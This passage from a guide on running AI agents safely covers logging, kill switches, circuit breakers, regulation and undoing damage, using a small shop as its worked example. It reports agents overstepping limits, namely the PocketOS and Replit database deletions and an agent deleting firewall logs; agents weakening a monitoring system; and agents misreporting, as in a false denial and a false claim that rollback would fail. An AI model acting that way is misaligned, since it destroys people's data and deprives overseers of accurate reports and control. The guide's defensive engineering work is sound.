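The model's text is still worth keeping because it can help explain why something happened. Anthropic revised its account of its test incidents after studying the models' reasoning more closely. But the shop should label this text as model output and check it against what other software recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cross-checking agents' reports against system logs and flagging differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions. In the shop, a program could check every email that promises a refund for a matching payment, to find customers who are waiting for money that isn't coming.

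### Keeping the component away from its logs and monitors

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the request came from outside the privileged IT team. The agencies advise companies to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

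Monitors need the same protection. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks and that one had then wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The shop can keep its log in a separate cloud account. The harness, gateway and payment software get credentials that can add entries but not change or delete them, and the model's tools get no access. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage, which blocks changes. An attacker who took over the harness could still add false entries, but the earlier ones would remain intact.

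A chain of fingerprints can reveal tampering with the log. Each fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from an entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone alters or removes an entry, the later codes no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, but the shop can detect this if it copies the latest fingerprint to a different system each day.

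Coding agents are harder to separate from their logs than the support assistant is, because they may edit the code that writes those logs. A person should approve any change to logging code, alert rules or the list of people who receive alerts. A separate program should also raise an alarm when log entries stop arriving.

The shop should also compare its log every day with the payment provider's records. If the provider lists 100 refunds and the log contains 97, either three refunds bypassed the gateway or someone removed entries. This check would detect a refund that an agent made with a stray credential, like the token in the PocketOS case.

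### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for log fields, so different vendors' tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model the software requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ, for example when a general model name points to a dated version that the provider later replaces.

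OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls and document searches, but the most useful fields are optional. With the default settings, the shop would record that the refund tool ran, but not the order or the amount. It also wouldn't record which documents the model had retrieved, so the investigator couldn't have searched the records for article 315. Even with document recording turned on, the convention specifies only a document's ID and relevance score, so the shop would have to add the version number.

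A larger gap, according to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, is that developers can see from the fields which software ran, but auditors also want to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints, which the fields don't record. The shop would need its own fields for the permission used, the policy decision and the approver.

The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. The shop can use them now, but it should stay on one version until it has tested the next, because a renamed field could break an alert without anyone noticing.

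### Personal data, size and retention

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs by default because they are often sensitive and large. A company that wants to keep the text can put it in the log entries, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in each entry. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live products with sensitive data or large volumes, partly because the company can then restrict who reads the text.

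Log size is a minor problem for the shop. If each ticket takes five model calls with 20 kilobytes of text each, 1,000 tickets a day produce 100 megabytes, or about 37 gigabytes a year. A company with ten million tickets a day would produce a terabyte daily. Much of that text is repeated, because the harness resends the system prompt and earlier messages with every call. Storing each prompt version once and saving only the new text from each call would reduce the volume considerably.

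Privacy is a bigger concern, because a year's log would hold the full text of 365,000 tickets, making it nearly as attractive to a thief as the customer database. The shop should therefore list the log in its inventory of sensitive data and let only a few employees read the full text.

The shop could make these choices:

| Data | How much to keep | What to remove | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of refunds, order changes, emails and refused calls | All | Names and addresses; keep the customer number | 13 months |
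| Records of look-ups | All | The data returned; keep the record's number | 13 months |
| Full text of runs that changed or sent something | All | Card numbers and passwords | 90 days |
| Full text of other runs | A random 5% | Card numbers and passwords | 30 days |

Sampling saves space but is a poor choice for recording actions. If the shop had kept a random 10% of its action records, the investigator would have found about nine of the 90 refunds, and a single leaked email would have had a 90% chance of leaving no record.

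Redaction can also destroy evidence. If software replaces every email address with the same placeholder, nobody can tell where a hijacked assistant sent the data. If each address gets its own code instead, an investigator can see, for example, that twelve emails went to the same address. The list that links codes to addresses should be stored separately, with tighter access controls.

Records kept only briefly may be deleted before anyone notices a slow failure. Anthropic took more than six months to find the earliest of its test incidents, so a six-month log would no longer have covered it. Keeping action records for 13 months also lets the shop compare this December with the last one. As soon as an investigation begins, staff should suspend automatic deletion of the records involved.

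### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems the law classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An assistant that answers tickets and pays small refunds probably falls outside these areas. If the shop used it to assess customers' credit, the duties could apply.

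The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The law lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

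*Article 19* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. These organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a risk as defined in the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed them:

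| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

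The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data in logs and doesn't allow companies to keep it longer than its purpose requires. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but the Act makes that minimum subject to data protection law. A company that wants to keep full prompts for years should therefore be able to justify doing so, which is easier if it separates them from the shorter action records.

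### Alerts and the first 30 days

Software should check new log entries as they arrive and alert someone when one looks suspicious, because a log read only after an incident can't limit the damage. Some events are always suspicious, so alerts for them can work from the first day. Examples are an attempt to open another customer's order, a mismatch with the payment provider's records, and a change to the alert rules.

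Other alerts depend on knowing what is normal. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning these alerts, and to start with the highest-risk agents. Rules designed for people don't transfer well to agents. For example, an older detection system can flag a coding agent as an intruder because it runs many processes at once.

The riskiest agents are therefore running while the company is still collecting the data. Default deny protects the product in the meantime because it doesn't depend on knowing what normal traffic looks like. The shop's daily refund cap also works from the start. For extra safety, the assistant could spend the month drafting replies and proposing refunds for employees to carry out. The company would still learn how many refunds it normally proposes.

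Suppose the component proposes 100 refunds on an average day. If requests were independent, the daily number would usually fall between 80 and 120, and an alert set to go off above 130 would do so by chance less than once a year. Sales and holidays would cause more false alarms than that.

Such an alert would have missed article 315. If one in five complaints about flickering lamps normally ends in a refund, the shop would have expected 28 refunds from the 140 tickets. The 62 extra refunds add only about three a day to the total. An alert on refunds for each type of complaint would have worked much better, because there were about 30 refunds for flickering lamps in the first week instead of the usual nine.

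A baseline can also be wrong. If the malicious article is already in use when the 30 days begin, the baseline will include the refunds it causes, so employees should check a sample of refunds before anyone sets the thresholds. A baseline recorded outside the holiday season will make January's returns look like an attack. A new model or system prompt can also shift the numbers, which is another reason to record the versions with every action. Once the thresholds are reliable, the shop can let the most serious alerts stop the assistant automatically.

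## Turning an AI feature off quickly

After an alert, someone still has to stop the assistant, and they shouldn't have to work out how while refunds are going out. A kill switch is a control prepared in advance that immediately stops an AI feature or part of it. The shop needs several, because most faults affect only part of what the assistant does.

### Switches of different reach

| Switch | When it fits | What the product does instead |
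|---|---|---|
| One tool | Refunds are wrong, but look-ups and replies are fine | The assistant collects the details and passes refunds to an employee |
| One customer | One account keeps sending hostile tickets | That customer's tickets go to an employee |
| Write actions only | The assistant is making wrong changes and nobody knows why | Read-only mode: it looks up orders and drafts replies, and employees do the rest |
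| Whole feature | The assistant has leaked data, or even its drafts are unreliable | Ordinary search of the help articles, a tracking page and a human queue |
| One model provider | The provider has an outage or has withdrawn the model | A second provider's model that the shop has already tested, or the human queue |

In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He says a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop that wastes money and is seldom carrying out a major attack. JetStream has a commercial interest in this view because it sells software that isolates and restarts single agents, but the shop's example supports it. When a bad help article led the assistant to refund flickering lamps without a photo, switching off the refund tool would have been enough.

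If the cause is unknown, the employee on duty should switch off all write actions first and limit the shutoff to fewer actions later. Read-only mode has to hold back outgoing email too, or the assistant can still leak what it reads. The switch for one customer is the weakest of the five, because an attacker can open another account. Changing the model provider won't help if the fault is in the shop's own data or permissions. The help search shouldn't depend on the same model as the assistant, or both may become unavailable at the same time.

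### What a feature flag leaves running

Most teams would build these switches as feature flags. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a running product on or off without a new release. Suppose an employee turns the assistant's flag off at 10:00. The chat box disappears from the website and new tickets go to staff, yet refunds may continue for several reasons:

- **Running tasks.** The harness may have read the flag only when it opened each ticket. A ticket that it opened at 9:59 continues to the end.
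- **Queued jobs.** If the shop pays refunds a day late, yesterday's refunds are waiting in a list. The program that pays them may never look at the flag.
- **Sub-agents.** A sub-agent can run in its own loop on another machine, and keep working after the agent that started it has stopped.
- **Live tokens.** Any program that holds a valid token can still call the payment software directly, and so can a thief.

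The gateway should therefore read the flag before every tool call, and the program that works through the queue should read it before every job. If either can't reach the flag service, it should treat write actions as switched off. An outage of the flag service would then stop refunds for a while. That is acceptable for a shop, but blocking write actions might not be acceptable in a hospital.

None of this affects a call that bypasses the gateway. Microsoft asks for a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and warns that secrets shared among several agents make revocation slow and incomplete. If the website's returns form used the same refund key as the assistant, revoking the key would also break the form, so an employee might hesitate to revoke it.

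### The shutdown order

The SANS and AWS guidance has containment act on four layers at once, according to Help Net Security. A script can start all four together. An employee who has to work by hand needs an order, and for the shop it could be this:

1. **Credentials and sessions.** Suspend the assistant's identity so that it can't obtain new tokens, revoke the tokens it already has, and end its open sessions.
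2. **Outgoing traffic.** Block the assistant's connections at the proxy and hold its unsent email. Leave the connection to the log open.
3. **Tools and state.** Have the gateway refuse every call, pause the queue and the sub-agents, and save a copy of the current contexts, memory notes and waiting jobs.
4. **Data access.** Close the assistant's access to customer records and the search index, and record the full text of everything that related components still do.

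The employee should revoke the assistant's credentials first, because this can also stop calls that bypass the gateway. But if the payment software checks tokens only locally, revoked tokens keep working for a while, so the employee should start by blocking the assistant in that software.

The third step freezes the assistant's work and deletes nothing. The shop has to keep any sandbox it would normally destroy after a task, because the sandbox may hold the only copy of a hostile file. A payment already sent to the payment provider should finish, so that the log contains its result. If software cuts the connection halfway, staff won't know whether the customer received her $40 and might pay her again.

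IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether agents that escape their limits could also disable their kill switch. Two OpenAI agents weakened a monitoring system, so the shop should keep its switches in an account that the assistant's identity can't access.

### Where the 30 minutes go

The earlier worst-case estimate assumed 60 refunds a minute at $500 each, with 30 minutes until the assistant stopped. Without the lower limits added later, that is $30,000 a minute:

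| Stage | Minutes | Loss | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | $300,000 | An automatic alert on the refund rate |
| Deciding | 4 | $120,000 | Permission for the employee on duty to stop the assistant without asking |
| Spreading the setting | 1 | $30,000 | Reading the flag before every refund |
| Token expiry | 15 | $450,000 | Checking with the identity service before every refund |

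Half the loss comes after the setting has reached every machine, while old tokens still work. This half is the easiest to prevent. If the payment software checks each token with the identity service, the worst case falls to $450,000.

Allowing four minutes for a decision assumes that the employee doesn't first have to assess the damage. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% of IT leaders believed they could find rogue agents, but only 26% expected to be able to assess the damage within minutes, IT Brew reports. The shop should let people stop the assistant as soon as they suspect a problem and assess the damage afterwards.

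### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, published minute-by-minute accounts of two outages in late 2025. Neither outage involved an agent, but one began with a data file for a machine-learning model and the other with a kill switch.

Cloudflare's bot detection uses a model that scores how likely it is that a request comes from a program instead of a person. The model relies on a file listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 traits, but the new file exceeded the limit of 200 in the software that read it. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

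At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time and made an attack look more likely. The engineers eventually stopped producing new files and restored an older one. Afterwards the company promised, among other things, more global kill switches for features.

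Such a switch would probably have saved less than an hour. Engineers weren't confident that the bot file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The switch could have saved more than those 53 minutes only if engineers had been willing to turn off features one after another to see what helped. At 13:05, before they knew the cause, they moved two services to an older version of the traffic software, where the same fault did less harm.

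The older version let traffic through but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told it to block bots blocked real people. A component that is switched off should return "no score", and the software that reads the score has to handle that result. If the shop turned off a model that rates refund requests for fraud, a default score of zero might make every request look honest.

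On 5 December 2025, a kill switch triggered an outage at Cloudflare. Engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed security flaw when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. The tool wasn't needed at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch for traffic rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old bug made it crash when it looked for the results the rule would have produced. Because the setting reached the whole network within seconds, the crash affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) classes this as a case of a system meant to improve reliability causing an outage.

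The two timelines divide into nearly the same stages as the shop's 30 minutes:

| Stage | Shop's estimate | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Deciding what to change | 4 minutes | 173 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Spreading the change | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

Automatic checks found both problems quickly, and the corrections spread just as fast. Engineers spent nearly all the time working out what to change, even though the company has far more of them than a shop does. The four minutes in the shop's estimate therefore look optimistic for any fault that staff have to diagnose before they act.

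The December outage also exposes a conflict between speed and safety. A kill switch has to work everywhere within seconds, but a safe change reaches a few machines first so that engineers can see whether anything breaks. Cloudflare now wants to release configuration changes gradually and monitor them, as it does with software. That suits most settings, but the shop would do better to keep its emergency stops fast and test every switch beforehand, in every situation where someone might use it.

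Its engineers also plan for software to "fail open", which here means letting traffic through without a score when a file is corrupt. A refund system should instead hold refunds until it can check them, because an unchecked refund can lose money, while an unscored visitor rarely does a website much harm.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple took weeks to turn off a faulty AI feature, and the delay wasn't due to trouble diagnosing the fault. Its iPhones used AI to shorten news alerts, and BBC readers received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December 2024. According to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, Apple suspended the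 summaries for news and entertainment apps. Willison (2024) wrote about the errors on 14 December and added the news of the planned suspension on 16 January, 33 days later.

Apple knew which feature was at fault and could have withdrawn it without understanding why the model made mistakes. Almost all of the delay came from deciding whether to withdraw it. To avoid the same delay, the shop could list in advance the events that require turning the feature off without further discussion, such as one confirmed email containing another customer's data.

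Turning the feature off was also slow, because Apple delivered the suspension in test releases of its operating systems. A phone would presumably keep the feature until its owner installed one of them or a later version. As Willison understood it, the model ran on the phone. A company whose model runs on customers' devices can have the app fetch a setting from the company's servers before each use, and keep the feature off if the setting is out of date.

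Apple did choose a narrow switch. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics.

### A circuit breaker for refunds

People can't decide within 20 seconds, so the shop also needs a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that acts when a measured limit is crossed. According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS guidance has breakers suspend an agent without a person's confirmation, because an agent won't reconsider after a warning as a person might.

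Suppose the refund service trips its breaker after 20 refunds in a minute. At 60 refunds a minute the limit comes after 20 seconds, and at $500 each the loss stops at $10,000. The details of the breaker matter a great deal:

| Arrangement | Loss in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| No breaker, 60 refunds a minute | $900,000 |
| A limit of 20 refunds a minute that resets every minute | $300,000 |
| A breaker that trips after 20 refunds and stays tripped | $10,000 |
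| The same breaker, but the fault pays only 19 refunds a minute | $285,000 |

A breaker that resets itself only limits the rate of refunds, so it has to stay tripped until a person resets it. The last row shows why the service also needs a limit over a longer period. If the breaker also trips after 30 refunds in an hour, it stops the slower fault at $15,000. The daily cap is a third such limit. With the $50 maximum per refund, the breaker would stop a fast fault at $1,000.

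A breaker on the total rate would have missed the bad article about flickering lamps, so the shop still needs its alerts for each type of complaint.

Other measurements can trip a breaker too. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials, according to IT Brew. The shop could suspend a session after five refused attempts to open other customers' orders and leave the rest of the assistant running.

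### False alarms and restarting

At 100 refunds a day, 20 in one minute wouldn't happen by chance, but it could easily happen for a good reason. A manufacturer might recall a lamp, and the shop might refund all 300 buyers at once. Or the shop might delay refunds and pay the whole day's list at 9 a.m., which would trip the breaker every morning. The breaker should therefore count refunds when the service accepts them, and staff should handle a recall as a separate batch that a person approves.

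During a false alarm, employees would handle about four refunds an hour, at a cost of roughly $1 each. One hour-long false alarm a week would cost the shop about $200 a year. Because false alarms would cost so little, the shop could lower the limit to five refunds a minute, which would cut the worst-case loss before the breaker trips from $10,000 to $2,500.

The greater danger is that employees who have reset the breaker after thirty false alarms will reset it the next time without checking why it tripped, much as reviewers stop reading approval requests. If most alarms are false, the shop should find out what causes them before it raises the limit.

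The assistant should be easier to stop than to restart. Any employee on support duty could stop it. To restart it, the shop could require approval from the head of customer support, who is responsible for the assistant, and from an engineer who can explain what went wrong or what now prevents it. No agent should be able to reset a breaker. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief shuts off the AI. If an outside firm supplies the assistant, the contract should settle this. A sensible term would let either side stop the assistant but require the shop's consent to restart it.

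The shop should restart the assistant in steps, beginning with look-ups, then drafts, then refunds. After a day's stop, 1,000 tickets may be waiting, including about 100 refund requests. If the assistant worked through them at full speed, it would trip the breaker again. On 18 November, after Cloudflare's main repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its customer dashboard, which worked poorly for another 50 minutes. The shop can release waiting tickets slowly and let employees take the oldest.

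Repairing what the assistant did before it stopped, and returning to an earlier model or prompt, are separate tasks for later sections.

### Stop requirements in law

An EU law requires a way to stop some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't apply yet. The United States has only proposals for such a requirement.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment | Adopted; applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
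| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Companies with very large AI systems and revenues | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Developers of advanced models | One attempt to fast-track it failed in September |
| AI INSIGHT Act (US House) | AI agents on federal civilian systems | Introduced |

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output. Cutting the power therefore doesn't meet the requirement if stopping partway through a task would be dangerous.

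Like the logging duties, this rule probably doesn't apply to the support assistant. A company whose system is high-risk shouldn't expect more time to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late, but it set fixed dates that apply regardless of when the standards appear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for a further extension.

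Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These include companies that didn't develop the system but operate a product that contains it.

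These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps. Serious incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct control over the system. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

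Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes events during structured testing, and that the breach began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

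The shop is far too small for the bill to cover, but the bill may cover the company that supplies its model. The shop could then lose the model to an order with little warning, because the supplier would have to notify users only as far as practicable. This is another reason to have a tested way to switch to a second provider.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's bill would also leave control of the switch with the companies. He tried to advance it in September by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The AI INSIGHT Act is closer to what the shop is doing. It would let federal agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit each agent to the access its job requires, and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House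 Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

### When stopping does harm

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. If such software catches dangerous combinations of drugs, switching it off removes that protection and may harm patients whom a slightly faulty model would have kept safe.

Even the shop would have trouble with a long shutdown. At two minutes a ticket, an employee can handle 240 tickets in eight hours. If the shop has kept only one support employee since it introduced the assistant, 760 of the day's 1,000 tickets will be unanswered at the end of the day. Other software may also depend on the assistant in ways nobody remembers. For example, a warehouse program that checks each night for return requests recorded by the assistant might find none and cancel the courier.

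Companies will hesitate to use a switch that does this much damage, so the objection is strong for a simple on/off switch but much weaker for the graded switches in the table at the start of this section. The US House of Representatives bill also takes this problem into account. Its suggested measures include slowing a system down, disabling one ability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

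A component can also fail without anyone switching it off, as on 18 November, so whoever depends on it needs a replacement in any case. For the prescription software, that might be a simpler checker with fixed rules, or a pharmacist with enough time. If the hospital has neither, it has a staffing problem that went unnoticed because the AI was doing the work. A breaker on such a component should move the work to the replacement automatically and without a gap. The shop needs only a list of everything that reads the assistant's output and an arrangement for extra staff on short notice.

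### A timed shutdown drill

Microsoft advises companies to test revocation the way they test whether features work, by practising how to disable an agent's identity and replace its credentials. The shop can do this in its test environment, with invented orders and a payment key that moves no money:

1. An engineer prepares everything that a feature flag might miss: a ticket in progress, a refund waiting for tomorrow, a sub-agent at work and an unexpired refund token.
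2. At a time that the support staff don't know, the engineer makes the assistant request 60 refunds a minute.
3. The staff respond as they would on a normal day, and software records the times.
4. After the stop, the engineer tries to get a refund through each of the four prepared routes. All should fail.
5. Someone opens a new ticket as a customer and waits for a person to answer it.
6. The two people responsible restart the assistant in steps.

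| Moment | Target after the fault begins |
|---|---|
| The breaker trips | 20 seconds |
| The alert reaches an employee | 1 minute |
| The employee uses the right switch | 5 minutes |
| The last tool call succeeds | 6 minutes |
| A person answers the new ticket | 15 minutes |

The shop should repeat the drill with the breaker disabled, because otherwise the breaker stops the refunds before anyone has to react. It should run at least one drill on a weekend evening and another without the usual login page. On 18 November most of Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to its dashboard because the login page depended on a service that was down, so they couldn't have used an emergency switch kept there.

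Drills with people can't cover every combination of switch and action, and an untested combination caused the December outage. Five switches and five kinds of action make 25 combinations, so software can test them all before each release. A few times a year, the shop should also turn off the live assistant for 15 minutes on a quiet morning. Employees would get about ten tickets and find out whether they still know how to answer them.

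The shop should go by when the payment software accepted the last refund, which may be well after the employee pressed the button. If that was 12 minutes after the fault began, the shop should replace the 30 minutes in its worst-case estimate with 12. At $30,000 a minute, the estimate for an assistant without a breaker or a cap would fall to $360,000.

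## Undoing actions and restoring data

If the shop needs 12 minutes to stop its assistant, staff must then repair whatever the assistant did in that time. They can fully reverse some actions, but they can only make up for others, and they can only apologise for a few.

### Which actions the shop can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever does the repair must have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An order edit in the shop can meet all three until the parcel leaves.

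When an action cannot be reversed exactly, a compensating action may help. This is a new action that offsets the first, such as asking a customer to pay again after a mistaken refund. She may refuse, and even if she pays, both the refund and the new payment stay on her statement.

| Action | Reverse | Offset | Only apologise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an order | Before dispatch | After dispatch, send the right item and collect the wrong one | If the customer needed it for a birthday that has passed |
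| Issue a refund | Before the payment goes out | Afterwards, ask the customer to pay again | Rarely necessary, since the shop bears the loss |
| Send an email | While the shop is still holding it | If it contained a wrong date, send a correction | If it gave private data to an outsider |

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. Such labels depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions, the new ratings matched the original labels for only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than originally labelled.

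Testing an undo command is safer than trusting its label. In one test, the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a version-control program, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. In another, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

### Designs that make repair possible

The shop has to set up most of its means of repair before anything goes wrong:

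| Design | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The order system saves the old value with every change | Someone has already acted on the wrong value |
| Soft delete | Deletion hides data but keeps it recoverable for a set time | The time runs out, or the component can also delete permanently |
| Staged changes | Changes collect in a draft that a person reviews before they take effect | The reviewer misses the mistake |
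| Delayed sending | Emails and payments wait in an outbox | Nobody notices the mistake before they leave |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | It costs a fee, or needs someone's consent |
| Separate backup | Another account holds a copy that the component's credentials cannot reach | The copy lacks the latest changes |

Holding every email for two hours would annoy customers who only want to know where their parcel is. The shop could answer these customers at once and hold only emails that announce a change to an order.

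As with the log, the program that writes the backups should be able to add copies but not delete them. A second live copy of the database usually repeats a deletion within seconds, so it can't replace a backup.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working in PocketOS's test environment deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6.

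In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes how an agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting, on its own initiative, a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The agent sent a single deletion request using a token meant for managing web domains. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored in it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated a list of the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text may read like a confession without reflecting any real understanding.

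The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had disappeared from the restored database, although the payment provider Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

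On Sunday, Crane posted that Railway had restored the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

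Some reports still describe the data as lost. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Tom's Hardware, however, updated its story to say the data had been restored, "apparently in full".

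Crane and Railway agree on most of the facts but emphasise different ones:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Railway's interface asked for no confirmation | The interface carried out an authenticated request, as it would for any script, but lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
| The backups | A copy in the same volume isn't a real backup | Railway also had copies at another site |
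| The recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Complete 30 minutes after its chief executive connected with Crane |
| The cause | Failures by Cursor and Railway, and a bad backup design | A "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token, and an outdated part of the interface |

The two recovery times are consistent because Railway's 30 minutes began long after the deletion, but the rental companies had to wait the whole weekend. Crane later praised the chief executive, Jake Cooper, for acting as soon as he found out. But Crane wrote in his first post that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply, so it isn't clear why the recovery took until Sunday.

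A week after the deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48-hour delay for the programming interface. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. With that delay, Crane could probably have undone the deletion in minutes. But 48 hours is short for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes data at 4 p.m. on Friday, the data is permanently lost at 4 p.m. on Sunday. The shop should keep deleted data for at least two weeks and send an alert whenever anyone deletes a database.

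### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live product. According to Fortune, the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns data to an earlier known state, would not work. Lemkin tried and got the data back. Fortune describes this as a manual recovery, while Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, says that Lemkin used the rollback function. Lemkin later said he should have challenged the agent's claim.

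Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, according to its chief executive, Amjad Masad. The separation matters most because it protects live data even if the agent ignores a code freeze.

At both companies, an agent doing development work reached live data and broke written rules. Both owners also received wrong or incomplete information about recovery, even though the data still existed. After a deletion, staff should therefore stop anything that might overwrite the remaining copies, ask the provider which copies it holds, and try to restore one, rather than rely on the agent's answer about recovery.

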